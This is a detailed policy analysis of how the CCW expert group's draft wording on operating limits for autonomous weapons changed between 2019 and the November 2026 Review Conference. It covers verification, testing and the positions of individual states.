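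Machine learning can also widen a limit without changing any setting. Suppose the order permits attacks on "army trucks", and the software keeps learning during the mission. After several strikes on trucks with canvas covers, it might start to treat any canvas cover as a sign of an army truck, even one on a market trader's vehicle. The draft's reference to machine learning covers this case only if mission parameters include the target profile as well as the name of the target, and an instrument ought to specify that they do. The simplest safeguard is to freeze the recognition software before launch.

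The rule also depends on what counts as human intervention. If a drone proposes a larger area and an operator who is watching eleven other drones taps "accept", a person has technically intervened. The December draft separately asks states to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily. An armed force could also require the operator to look at the added area before the software allows the change.

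### What another state could check

Limits set in software are much harder to inspect than physical ones. An inspector can open a shell and count its submunitions, or measure the warning sign on a minefield fence. But a drone set to search for two hours looks the same as one set for ten, and its crew can change the setting in seconds. Orders are usually secret. Inspectors with access to the source code could confirm that a drone is able to keep to a boundary, but not which boundary its crew entered on a given mission.

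States are unlikely to grant such access anyway. Türkiye said for the record that nothing in the expert group's report should be read as requiring states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data, according to the automatic United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026. Compulsory inspections would also need a treaty, and the Review Conference did not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate one (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

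Tests can provide some of the missing evidence. To find out whether a drone keeps to its limits, testers can jam its navigation near a boundary, let its time run out while a target is in view, or show it a fifth target after it has made its four permitted strikes. The right behaviour is known in advance, so foreign observers could judge the result without seeing any code. They would learn whether the drone can obey its limits, but not what limits its crews will set in a war.

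Testing recognition takes much more work. If a drone attacks none of 149 civilian trucks in independent trials, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 2%. To show a rate below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 trials without a mistake. Trials under the same conditions provide much weaker evidence, because 149 passes over the same few trucks on one sunny afternoon show almost nothing about how the drone performs at dusk or in snow. The ICRC therefore had good reason to ask states in August 2026 to keep a requirement for testing in "realistic and variable operational environments".

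Legal reviews could record the limits a weapon needs. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires the treaty's parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider its normal or expected use, so they could approve a drone only for the open sea, or only for searches of up to two hours. The ICRC holds that a change in how the weapon selects or engages targets requires a new review, even if the change comes from the weapon's own learning. Sari adds that, under the expert group's broad description of autonomous weapons, states might also have to review sensors and other equipment that only feed data to a weapon. That would be burdensome, but a review of the drone alone could miss an error from a sensor elsewhere in the network.

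Other governments would probably see little of these reviews. The December draft encouraged states to exchange practices voluntarily, with allowances for national security and commercial secrecy, so a state could explain how it conducts reviews without disclosing any results. Acheson reported complaints that the draft only recommended legal reviews, testing and training. In March, Stop Killer Robots called in *Box IV* (2026) for these provisions to become legal requirements. Binding wording would give a state's own lawyers more authority to delay a weapon that had failed its tests, even if no foreign inspector saw the results.

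After a strike, logs can show whether the weapon obeyed its limits. A useful log would record the settings at launch, every later change and who approved it, and the time, position and sensor image for each engagement. A single-use munition destroys its memory when it explodes, so it would have to transmit the data beforehand. If it cannot, the launcher can at least keep a copy of the settings. The December draft required states to have effective internal mechanisms for investigating and reporting incidents that may involve violations of IHL, and logs would give those investigators evidence. A foreign government would have more reason to distrust a log, because the armed force that owns it can withhold or alter it. Depositing a digital fingerprint of each log with a neutral body soon after the mission would expose later changes without revealing the contents, although it could not prove that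 the original entries were true.

Armed forces have the best opportunity to demand such features when they buy a weapon. SIPRI made a similar point in its notice for a March 2026 briefing, which the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) lists on its page for the expert group. The notice describes procurement as the phase in which states conduct legal reviews, specify how people and machines will interact, and check that a system works as required (assurance).

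Outsiders can also collect their own evidence. Inspectors could measure a munition's fuel capacity to work out its maximum endurance, and count the weapons a drone carries to work out the maximum number of strikes it could make. Investigators could use wreckage, satellite images and witnesses to establish where and when a strike took place, but they would need to know the limit to show that the strike broke it. States could publish a maximum search time for each type of weapon while keeping the settings for individual missions secret. If a state had declared a maximum of two hours and investigators could show that one of its munitions struck a truck five hours after launch, the state would have to explain the difference.

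## How the expert group's wording changed

Investigators can hold a state to a two-hour search limit only if the state has accepted one. The parties to the CCW came closest to a shared commitment in a few lines on operating limits, which their expert group redrafted from 2024 to September 2026. Saying that states "must" limit duration leaves them less freedom than saying they "should", and adding "when necessary" lets each state decide whether its weapons need a limit.

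### The report of September 2026

The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September 2026. The elements of a possible instrument are in the report's conclusions. In den Bosch, the group's chair, summarised them the following week for the committee preparing the Review Conference. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, he listed:

- a characterisation of the weapons
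- an affirmation that IHL applies, with related prohibitions and regulations
- a requirement of control and human judgement, with measures for exercising it
- steps to reduce risks over a weapon's life cycle
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

He did not mention limits on types of target, duration, area or number of engagements.

A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye said that the rule on changes to mission parameters was in paragraph 36D, according to the United Nations transcript. In December 2025 that rule was in the same list of measures as the operating limits, so any surviving limits would most likely be in paragraph 36. Türkiye also said that paragraphs 31, 32, 34, 37, 41 and 42 used the word "must". It did not name paragraph 36, but said that its list was not exhaustive.

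These statements leave unconfirmed whether all four limits survived in the adopted text, and whether states "must" or only "should" apply them. The earlier drafts can't settle this, because delegations were still negotiating this part of the text on the evening of 3 September. They do show which wordings the group considered and what a commander would have been expected to do under each.

### Principles without limits

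The group's first agreed rules were eleven guiding principles, which the parties endorsed in November 2019. They set no limits on target types, duration or geographic area. Some affirm that IHL applies fully to these weapons and that people remain responsible for decisions to use them. Others cover legal reviews, the chain of command, risk assessments and protection against hacking and theft.

The principle closest to the later limits concerns human–machine interaction. Under this principle, the interaction should ensure that any use of the weapon is lawful, and states should consider the operational context and the weapon's capabilities when deciding how much interaction they need. None of the eleven principles included a time limit. An air force could have followed them all while launching radar-hunting munitions with no programmed end to their search, provided its lawyers judged each launch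 lawful. The context might have persuaded the lawyers to insist on a time limit, but the principles did not require one.

Limits entered an agreed text in May 2023, in the group's report. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) summarises the report as stating that countries must comply with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle. The report also said that, "when necessary", states "should, inter alia," limit the types of target that a system can engage, limit the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation, and train and instruct its operators.

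"Should" makes this a recommendation, and "inter alia" means that states may need other measures too. "When necessary" is less clear, but it presumably means "when necessary for compliance", since the preceding sentence is about compliance with the law. If an attack would be unlawful without a time limit, the law already requires the commander to set one or call off the attack, so "should" is too weak. If the attack would be lawful without one, the condition is not met and the recommendation does not apply. On this reading, the 2023 report added a list of useful methods to existing law and left each state to judge when it needed them.

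### The first rolling texts

In den Bosch proposed his rolling text during the second session of 2024 as a synthesis of states' suggestions until then. He revised it on 8 and 26 November. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists further versions from 2025. The chair updated the first three parts, which diplomats called "boxes", on 5 and 6 March, issued a new consolidated text on 12 May, and reworked the first box again in September.

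The version he described to UN members in 2025 gave a cap on engagements as an example of how to apply the limits, not as a separate limit. Some early versions also contained the by-nature rule, which was much firmer than a general call to limit target types.

The May 2025 version became a reference point for states that wanted to start negotiating. In September 2025 Brazil told the group, on behalf of 42 countries, that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, although still a work in progress. By 4 September 2026 more than 70 states had taken this position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The chair kept changing the text after the 42 countries endorsed it, so their statement does not show what they thought of the later wording on limits.

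### The December 2025 draft

The version of 18 December 2025 presented its wording as provisionally agreed by the group, with the warning that no part had consensus until the whole text did. The operating limits were in its third part, which moved from prohibitions to recommended measures.

| | 2019 principles | 2023 report | December 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb | No limits | "Should" | "Should" |
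| Condition | – | "When necessary" | None |
| Purpose of the limits | – | Compliance with international law | Effects that the users can anticipate and control |
| Types of target | – | Yes | Yes, and separately "military objects" |
| Duration | – | Yes | Yes |
| Area | – | "Geographical scope" | "Geographical scope" and "a defined perimeter" |
| Number of engagements | – | Only as part of "scale" | Yes |

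Paragraph III.6 of the draft by the GGE on LAWS stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" was needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. Under paragraph III.7, states "should ensure" such judgement and control through, "inter alia", five measures. Measure A was a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations. Measure C, discussed above, concerned changes to mission parameters. Measures B, D and E contained the limits on target types, duration and geographic area.

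#### Paragraph III.7B: anticipating effects

Under measure B, states should ensure that those responsible for a weapon's use can adequately anticipate and control its effects, "including by limiting or otherwise restricting the scale of the operation". Scale included "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements" that the weapon could undertake autonomously.

The limits thus became a means to a stated end, and a lawyer can test whether a given limit serves it. This is close to the ICRC's argument from foreseeability. Under the 2023 wording, an officer who set a ten-hour limit could say that the state had limited duration. The same limit would not satisfy measure B if nobody could anticipate what would be in the search area in the tenth hour.

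The same wording could also excuse a state from setting a particular limit. A navy might argue that its captain can anticipate and control the effects of a ship's gun without a cap on engagements, because the gun fires only at objects approaching the ship at missile speed. "Otherwise restricting" seems to allow this, since a condition such as "only while under attack" could be used instead of a numerical cap. That flexibility makes sense for the gun, but a less careful force could claim it for a drone that searches for lorries. The text no longer included the condition "when necessary", but "adequately" left states some of the same freedom.

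"Operation" is ambiguous too. The 2023 report referred to the operation of the weapon system, but the December draft referred only to "the operation", which in military usage can mean a whole offensive. An army could limit an offensive with 200 loitering munitions to three weeks and one province, and claim to have limited the duration and geographical scope of "the operation", while each munition searched for as long as its fuel lasted. The final words of the measure suggest that "the operation" means the weapon system's operation, because they refer to what the weapons can do autonomously, but it is unclear whether those words apply to the whole list or only to the number of engagements. Adding "each time a person activates the system" would have removed the ambiguity.

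Measure B also has to be read with paragraph III.2, earlier in the draft, which prohibited the use of these weapons if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited", as IHL requires in the circumstances. A commander who ignored the recommendation might therefore break the prohibition. For example, a commander who sent a munition to search a busy valley for an unlimited time, with no way of knowing who would be there, could hardly defend the launch on the grounds that the recommendation used only the word "should". But the prohibition went no further than IHL, so states that disagreed about how much foresight IHL already requires would also disagree about what III.2 prohibited.

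#### Paragraph III.7D: ending the attack

Measure D let states choose between timely deactivation by people and a built-in mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. The draft's undefined term "self-deactivation" weakened the measure further. If the term meant the same as in Amended Protocol II, the landmine protocol, a munition with an ordinary single-use battery would satisfy the measure without any added mechanism, however long the battery lasted.

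Unlike the landmine rules, the draft did not require the mechanism to be reliable or to have a backup. It also did not link the mechanism to the time limit in measure B. For example, an order might limit the search to 40 minutes while the munition's battery lasted six hours. This would appear to satisfy both measures, but if the software failed to end the search, the munition could go on attacking for more than five hours past the limit. A clause requiring the mechanism to take effect when the permitted duration ends would have closed this gap.

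#### Paragraph III.7E: perimeter and "military objects"

Under measure E, states were asked to limit the weapons to "a defined perimeter" and to restrict their use to "military objects", in order to reduce the likelihood of harm to civilians. Measure B also covered geographical scope, but its purpose was to make effects foreseeable. A sensible boundary does both, but a boundary can make effects foreseeable without reducing civilian harm. For example, a commander may be able to foresee that a strike in a crowded district would kill civilians. That might satisfy measure B, but measure E would be a reason to draw the boundary elsewhere.

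"Military objects" is a strange expression, because Additional Protocol I speaks of "military objectives" and does not define "military objects". There are at least three ways to read it:

- It could be a loose way of saying "military objectives". The measure would then add almost nothing to the principle of distinction, and an ammunition lorry would be a permitted target.
- It could mean objects that are military in themselves. The lorry would be off limits, and the measure would come close to the by-nature rule in earlier versions.
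- It could stress the word "objects". Since lawyers normally use that word for things and not for people, the measure would recommend against using autonomous weapons to attack soldiers in the open.

The third reading would be the most far-reaching, and probably few delegations intended it. A ban on targeting people was a prominent demand, and some observers were still making it in January 2026, which suggests they did not think the draft already contained one. The wording does not make clear which of the other two readings is correct. This may be why the phrase was tolerable both to states that wanted to attack lorries, which could accept it in the first sense, and to states that wanted the by-nature rule, which could accept it in the second. But it also means that these states had not agreed on whether lorries could be attacked.

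#### The force of the whole list

Paragraph III.8 also affected how much weight the limits had. It stated that designers, developers and users "must" take the prohibitions, requirements and measures into account. This duty was weak, because a manufacturer would have had to consider a locked maximum search time but could then have decided against it.

The first part of the draft also stated that a weapon does not fall outside the characterisation merely because a human operator sets the parameters of its targets. Under this wording, a state could not have argued that a drone with carefully chosen operating limits was no longer autonomous and therefore exempt from the remaining rules, such as those on legal review.

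### From the June text to the July draft

At the end of the March 2026 session, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, still had to decide where to put the elements. According to the United Nations transcript of 6 March, he told the group that he could include them in the report's conclusions or attach them as an annex, as the group had done with the guiding principles. He chose the conclusions. At that time he did not plan to include recommendations about what should follow the group's mandate, but the report that the group adopted in September included two.

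The order of the summer's drafts matters for tracing the limits, and in den Bosch set it out when he opened the last session on 31 August. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records these steps:

1. On 5 June he issued a new rolling text, without the boxes.
2. On 7 July he circulated a draft final report, which incorporated the June text as subsection A of its conclusions.
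3. On 11 August he sent out additional suggestions for wording. They were meant to stimulate discussion and did not revise the July draft.
4. On 14, 18 and 25 August the parties discussed the suggestions informally.

The July draft incorporated the June text, so comments on the substance of one also apply to the other. In August the ICRC (2026) was still asking for the by-nature rule, so neither text can have contained it in a form the ICRC considered adequate. The list of measures had already lost the words "by nature" by the December version, which referred only to "military objects".

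The rule had been missing for months when In den Bosch presented his final redraft on 3 September without explaining the omission. It is therefore hard to tell whether delegations rejected the rule itself or objected to making it part of a document for all parties. The rule would not have restricted a navy that uses autonomous guns only against missiles, but it would have ruled out an important use of drones for an army planning to send them after supply lorries.

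The ICRC (2026) also asked the parties to keep provisions already in the July draft, including the prohibitions in paragraphs 31 to 34, and singled out paragraph 32. The numbering appears to follow the December draft, in which the second of four prohibitions concerned effects that nobody can anticipate and limit. If so, the ICRC was defending the provision that can give operating limits most of their legal force. With that provision, a text that left out every recommended limit would still prohibit some attacks carried out without those limits.

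### The redraft of 3 September

The group began its last week with two sets of wording, the July draft and the August suggestions. In den Bosch reminded delegations that they had the meeting room for only 30 more hours. On Thursday morning, 3 September, he circulated a revised report and explained the changes paragraph by paragraph, according to that day's transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

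In den Bosch's most visible cut was the former paragraph 34, which Austria said had dealt with manufacturing and other issues. The paragraph probably developed from one in the December draft under which states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that they cannot use lawfully. In den Bosch said some delegations could not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. He did not want to replace it with "should", which might dilute states' existing obligations, so he removed the paragraph and suggested that future negotiations might return to the subject. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the removal.

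The same dilemma affects operating limits, but less severely. If existing law already requires a commander to set a time limit for a particular attack, "should" understates the obligation. If it does not, "must" would create a new obligation, and the group had no mandate to do that. States disagree about which limits the law already requires, so they could not easily agree on the verb. "Should" avoids that dispute if accompanied by a statement that existing obligations remain unchanged, which may explain why it had been the verb for the limits in both 2023 and December 2025.

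The chair explained the measures on human control less clearly. He had split one sub-paragraph of paragraph 37 in two. Some delegations had told him that its main point was at the beginning, so he made the beginning a separate provision. He kept the rest as a new provision because many considered it essential. He then described a provision in the same paragraph as "in essence" in line with the 2023 report, with clarification to make it operational, but the transcript does not give that provision's letter.

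Both remarks would fit the operating limits. Measure B of the December draft began with the ability to anticipate and control effects and then set out the limits, so the chair could have divided it there. He could also have returned to the list of limits in the 2023 report. But measure A also began with a main point, the chain of command, followed by detail about the human assessment of legal obligations. Splitting either measure would have moved the rule on mission parameters from C to D, where the chair's presentation seems to place it, so the letter D alone cannot show which one he split.

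If the chair did separate the limits from the duty to anticipate effects, the recommendation to limit duration would be harder to evade by arguing that a weapon's effects are predictable anyway. But a lawyer would no longer have a test for judging whether ten hours was too long. If the chair also restored the words "when necessary", the clause would be weaker than in December on both counts.

The rule on mission parameters changed less. The December draft had said "significantly". In den Bosch used "material" throughout the redraft to describe the degree of change, because terms such as "substantially" were ambiguous. "Material" is somewhat better, since lawyers often use it for a change that would have affected someone's decision. If a drone extends its search area by 2%, the change in size is not substantial, but it is material to the commander who approved the area if the extra strip contains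 a school. Somebody still has to decide in advance which changes count as material, because the drone's software cannot make that legal judgment during flight.

Another amendment reduced what armed forces are expected to know about their weapons. Under the December text, states were to ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood". In den Bosch said on 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure, and changed the text so that states should ensure that these things *can be* understood. A state could satisfy this by providing good manuals and test results, even if the officer who sets the time limit has not read them. In den Bosch gave the preparatory committee the same wording a week later, so the change evidently survived into the adopted report.

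First reactions to the redraft were mostly favourable. South Korea and Canada were ready to accept the text as it stood, and France could live with it. Switzerland called it the minimum basis for moving forward and warned against weakening it further. The United States wanted the text to state legal principles accurately and to mark clearly whatever was not a legal principle, a distinction that affects the choice between "must" and "should".

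### The last day and a half

In den Bosch left paragraph 25 (the definition) and paragraphs 34 to 37 out of the public discussion planned for that afternoon. He said that many delegations regarded paragraphs 34 to 37 as a package, which they would discuss informally in the evening. The text on human control, including the measures in paragraph 37, therefore went to a meeting with no public transcript.

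The paragraph numbers suggest that the draft then got shorter. The rule on mission parameters was in paragraph 37 on Thursday morning and in paragraph 36 by the time Türkiye spoke on Friday. On Thursday, the elements ran to at least paragraph 47 and the recommendations came after them, but Türkiye referred to a recommendation in paragraph 46. If the automatic transcripts have the numbers right, the draft lost at least two paragraphs in little more than a day, one of them in or before the package on human control. The group may have merged paragraphs without losing their content, so the numbers don't show how much it gave up.

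Austria told the preparatory committee that the group had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental" changes at the last minute, but it still considered the result a solid basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) similarly said that the group's report did not fully reflect the progress made but was sufficient for negotiations to begin. In den Bosch acknowledged that each delegation felt it had made difficult concessions, and said this did not mean the work was complete.

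The name of the central requirement may also have changed. The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but in September both the chair and Türkiye spoke of control and human judgement without "context-appropriate". They may only have been shortening the phrase. If the adopted text omits the qualifier, states that want fixed requirements may welcome the change, but so may states that want the phrase to mean as little as possible. "Context-appropriate" at least implied tighter limits for a commander operating over a town than for one at sea.

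The new definition also affects what the limits apply to. The chair's June text described a weapon with "functionally integrated technological components", while the adopted version refers to a combination of weapons and components "operating together". In den Bosch said that the new words conveyed the same meaning and avoided terms that delegations understood differently. Sari, writing in EJIL:Talk!, doubts this because components can operate together in a much looser network. A cap of six engagements could then apply to one drone or to all the drones and sensors that share information, depending on what a state counts as the system.

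Türkiye agreed, but with conditions that weaken the verbs. It understood "must" to describe only obligations that a state already has under the treaties it has joined and other applicable law, and it did not accept that the wording reflected settled customary law. It also insisted that the elements created no new obligations. Türkiye's statement does not bind the other parties, but because the group decides by consensus, anyone who later claimed that all parties had accepted the elements as law would have to address it.

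### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group asked the Review Conference to consider and endorse the elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", and to decide by consensus how the group's work might continue. Endorsement would have given the September wording more weight as a starting point, but the reservation meant that any party could still reopen any part of it.

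The conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on Saturday the 21st, after a night of negotiations. Two Swiss accounts, both of which Ziegler reproduces in part, give different impressions of the outcome. Switzerland's foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the proceedings, announced that states had agreed on a mandate to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the use of these weapons, and called this a significant step forward. The news service Swissinfo reported a minimal consensus. Nearly 100 countries had supported negotiations on a legally binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, but the United States and others opposed a specific mandate for such negotiations.

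The two accounts are compatible. The parties agreed to draft an instrument without agreeing that it would be legally binding. The word "instrument" can cover a protocol to the CCW, a political declaration or a set of guidelines. The new mandate, which runs until 2028, goes further than the previous one, under which the group formulated only elements of an instrument. It is less clear how far the September elements will constrain the drafters, and whether they will start from the wording on limits the group adopted or reopen the choices the chair made between December and September.

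A clause on limits can bind states only if the instrument is legally binding and the verb is mandatory. If a protocol repeated that states "should" limit duration, a party that set no limit would not breach it. Amended Protocol II is a binding treaty, but its rule on scattered anti-vehicle mines is similarly weak because it applies only "to the extent feasible". A state that ignored a political declaration saying it "must" limit duration would face criticism but would not breach a treaty. Armed forces could still copy either version into their manuals, where it would bind their own officers.

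If the drafters produce a protocol, the parties will have to adopt it by consensus. Under the convention, it would enter into force six months after twenty states have notified their consent to be bound, and it would bind only the states that have consented.

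## Where states differ

A protocol's operating limits would bind only the states that joined it. Governments disagree about whether existing law already requires such limits, whether new rules should be binding, who should set the numerical limits, and whether autonomous weapons may attack people at all. Support for a treaty does not always come with support for limits on time and area. Eleven states that wanted a treaty in 2022 proposed one with neither limit, while the United States, which opposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules, has a rule on both for its own forces.

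### Two drafts with opposite gaps

Many governments have set out their views in working papers. Reaching Critical Will lists papers from 2025 by India and by eleven European states, the latter on the "human element", and UNODA lists papers from 2026 by Egypt and Türkiye. Two groups of states have drafted whole sets of articles. *Draft Protocol VI* (2022), by Argentina, Ecuador, Costa Rica and others, would be a binding treaty. *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023), by Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, would only explain existing law and suggest ways to comply with it. The table compares their clauses with those of the rolling text before the GGE on LAWS in December 2025.

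| | Draft Protocol VI (2022) | Draft articles (2023) | Rolling text (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of target | No clause | Consider measures to "control, limit, or otherwise affect" them | States "should" limit them, and use the weapons only against "military objects" |
| Duration and area | No clause | Consider measures to "control, limit, or otherwise affect" them | States "should" limit both, with "a defined perimeter" |
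| Ending an attack | Operators can "deactivate, terminate, or abort" | Self-destruct and similar mechanisms are possible features | Deactivation by people, an automatic mechanism, or both |
| Legal force | Binding on its parties | Creates no legal obligation | Undecided |

Draft Protocol VI relies on "meaningful human control", which it defines partly as the ability of operators to supervise a weapon effectively, intervene and abort. A munition without a data link would not meet that part of the definition even if it searched an empty field for five minutes, but a drone that hunted lorries across a province for a day might, as long as an operator could watch it and call it off. The draft therefore depends heavily on supervision, which people do badly over long periods.

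The draft's main prohibition also has a drafting flaw. It covers weapons whose autonomous functions are designed for attacks outside meaningful human control "and" whose use does not comply with IHL or the dictates of public conscience. Read literally, the prohibition applies only when both conditions are met, so a weapon that nobody controlled would be legal until its use broke some other rule. The sponsors probably did not intend that. The draft also lets the parties add an annex of technical provisions and update it regularly, so they could agree on figures for duration and area later.

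The draft articles mention every operating limit but require little. They list the limits as examples of the "potential precautions or features" that states should consider during development. A state could consider a two-hour timer, reject it and still comply with this clause, provided that commanders could still anticipate and control the weapon's effects as the law requires.

The articles on proportionality and precautions also mention time and area, but as facts for the commander to weigh. Commanders should consider information about the civilians likely to be in the area while the weapon is operating, and about how many lawful targets it may find there. Precautions may include changing where or when the operation takes place. These judgments assume that the weapon's operation is limited in area and duration, since nobody can estimate how many civilians will enter an area of unknown size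 over an unknown period. But the articles do not specify whether an order, a software setting or the weapon's fuel capacity should set those limits.

One clause in the six states' articles would let commanders operate an autonomous weapon inside a location that is itself a military objective, to keep enemy forces out. A narrow mountain pass could qualify. The ICRC's by-nature rule would forbid this, because a pass is a military objective only by location. Under the articles, the weapon should be reliable enough to keep its force inside the pass, which is the closest they come to a firm limit on area.

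### Existing law, good practice or new law

Russia told the committee preparing the Review Conference in September 2026 that IHL applies fully to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions or prohibitions. According to the automatic United Nations transcript, Russia added that these weapons had big advantages and could cause less harm, but it gave no examples.

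Further rules may still be needed even though IHL applies fully. IHL already applied to landmines, but its general rules did not settle how long a scattered anti-personnel mine could remain in place until states set a 30-day limit in 1996. Those general rules also do not settle how long a munition may search for a radar.

The United States and its co-sponsors accept that existing law can have effects that resemble operating limits. Their draft articles allow developers to produce an autonomous weapon only if people can anticipate and control its effects as distinction and proportionality require in the circumstances. A time limit is one way to meet that standard, but a commander who can meet it by other means does not need one. This is a coherent reading of the law, but it leaves investigators with little to check. To show that a weapon's ten-hour search for targets was unlawful, they would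 have to reconstruct what the commander knew and expected.

Türkiye also tied every duty to existing law in its statement of 4 September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, it said that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL". Türkiye, the United States, Israel, India and Pakistan have not joined Additional Protocol I. A rule in the Protocol binds these states only if it is also customary law or appears in another treaty they have joined. A word such as "must" could therefore matter more to them than to France or Germany, which already have many of these duties under the Protocol.

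At the March 2026 session, some delegations objected to concepts such as human control because the words do not appear in IHL, according to Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Pakistan answered that states should instead ask whether the safeguards could deal with the problems of this century. The ICRC agreed that the text should do more than restate the law. It wanted states to explain how the rules apply to autonomous weapons and to add specific measures for the difficulties these weapons cause.

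Pakistan's answer is persuasive about what states may do, since they write new treaties to add rules, but it does not show that any particular limit is a good one. It carries a risk for states that believe existing law already requires limits. If they argue too strongly that a new rule is needed, an armed force can reply that its open-ended searches are lawful until the rule takes effect. Panama tried to prevent that argument in September by insisting that nobody could interpret the group's elements in a way that conflicts with existing obligations, such as the ban on indiscriminate attacks.

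The question came up again at the Review Conference. Løvold reported that a draft mandate from the middle of that week suggested a protocol would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". Under such a mandate, supporters of a fixed limit would first have to persuade every party that existing law was not enough.

### Control, or judgement and care

In March 2026 the United States refused to accept the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. Varella reported that many delegations objected that the new phrase would not be enough to protect civilians or uphold the law. She connects the refusal with a dispute in which the American government pressed the AI company Anthropic to change terms that bar the use of its model in fully autonomous weapons. The American position predates the dispute, which may have hardened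 it. The draft articles already avoided a general requirement of human control in 2023.

The American phrase also draws on earlier texts. In 2019 the expert group agreed that compliance with IHL requires people to make certain judgements in good faith, based on the information available to them at the time. The 2023 draft articles reprint that conclusion in an annex and require combatants to rely on autonomous functions only in good faith and with due diligence.

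A standard of "control" supports operating limits much more strongly than one of "judgement and care", because it covers power over the weapon as well as how the commander decides. Suppose a commander studies a valley for an hour, honestly and carefully concludes that an open-ended search would be safe, and launches a munition that nobody can recall. The commander has exercised judgement and care, but if the munition has no timer and no boundary, the commander has little control over what it does in the sixth hour.

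The September report refers to "control and human judgement". If "human" applies only to "judgement", software could exercise the "control". Human Rights Watch (2026) recommended linking "human" to both words. France and Italy said afterwards that the report recognises human control, and Italy added that people may exercise it "directly or indirectly". Türkiye said the words should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

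A state that rejects constant supervision should find it harder to reject limits on time and area, because those limits have to make up for weak supervision. It could still insist on setting the maximum duration and area itself.

American and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards from the text on the last day of the September session, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (Tan, 2026). Under the deleted passages, the weapons had to work predictably and reliably, users were asked to consider ethics, and people had to review AI-identified military targets before a strike. The United States and Russia each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. The Post relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (IANS, 2026) gives the same account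 of the review requirement.

A duty to review every target before a strike, if taken literally, would have gone further than any operating limit, because a weapon that waits for such a review is not autonomous in the sense used in these talks. The deleted clause may have been looser than the newspaper summaries suggest. The December draft would have required only a human assessment of legal obligations, which a commander could perhaps make once for a whole mission.

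Several governments described other gaps in the report to the preparatory committee the following week. France said the missing elements that needed more work included limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on applying human judgement and control. In December that guidance had included the operating limits, so Panama's complaint may mean that some of them were removed. But Italy said the report still contained measures that put control and judgement into practice, so the group cannot have deleted the whole list.

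France's remark is hard to reconcile with Türkiye's reading of paragraph 36(d). Türkiye said that the paragraph did not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation". Delegations were still editing the text when Türkiye spoke, so they may have removed or weakened the rule that evening. Alternatively, France may have considered the remaining wording too weak to count as a limit.

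If 36(d) did survive, "self-protection" could create a large exception. A commander might authorise a drone to attack radars and protect itself. On a broad reading, the drone could then kill a crew that fired a missile at it, even though the order listed only radars as targets. On a narrower reading, it could evade and jam, but not attack a type of target outside the order. Türkiye did not specify which reading it meant.

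### Who chooses the limits

Russia accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with IHL, but wants each state to decide the "specific forms and methods" of that control. A state could then supervise every munition, set a timer, or rely on the quality of its software. Austria told the same meeting that states needed legal clarity and should avoid "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations", which could undermine international law.

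To illustrate Austria's concern, suppose three allied forces send munitions into the same valley after the same reconnaissance flight. Under their national rules, one force's munitions stop searching after 30 minutes, another's after two hours, and the third's when the fuel runs out. A family that returns to the valley after three hours is in danger only from the third force's munitions, but it has no way of knowing that, and the other two forces' shorter limits do not protect it.

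India is closer to Russia on who should set the limits, but it is more willing to discuss them. It told the committee that states "inhabit different security realities" and proposed using the expert group to compare how governments apply the agreed elements at home. The United States also suggested voluntary exchanges of practice. Such exchanges could show whether armed forces already use similar time limits for similar missions. If they do, a common rule would be easier to draft. However, a government could take part for years without changing its practices.

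The draft articles leave much of the choice to commanders and planners, who assess which precautions are feasible. Under the articles, states should also issue rules of engagement or other orders "circumscribing the use" of the weapon. That provision allows a government to set limits for all its commanders but does not specify what the limits should be.

Positions on duration and area are closer than they appear from the dispute over a treaty, since even the ICRC has proposed no general maximum for either. Russia might still object to a treaty that let commanders set these limits in each order, but most of the United States' reasons for preferring flexibility would not apply to it.

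The dispute over types of target is harder to resolve this way. A rule that autonomous weapons may attack only objects that are military by nature applies equally at sea and in a town, and it takes a choice away from the commander. An army that wants to attack supply lorries cannot treat the rule as flexible. It might find a short search time easier to accept, since it could launch another munition when the first ran out of time.

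### What the United States requires of its own forces

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it on 25 January 2023. Under the revised version, which Sari (2026) cites, testing must help ensure that a weapon completes its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with what its commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get more operator input before continuing. The 2012 version mentioned the timeframe but not the geographic area.

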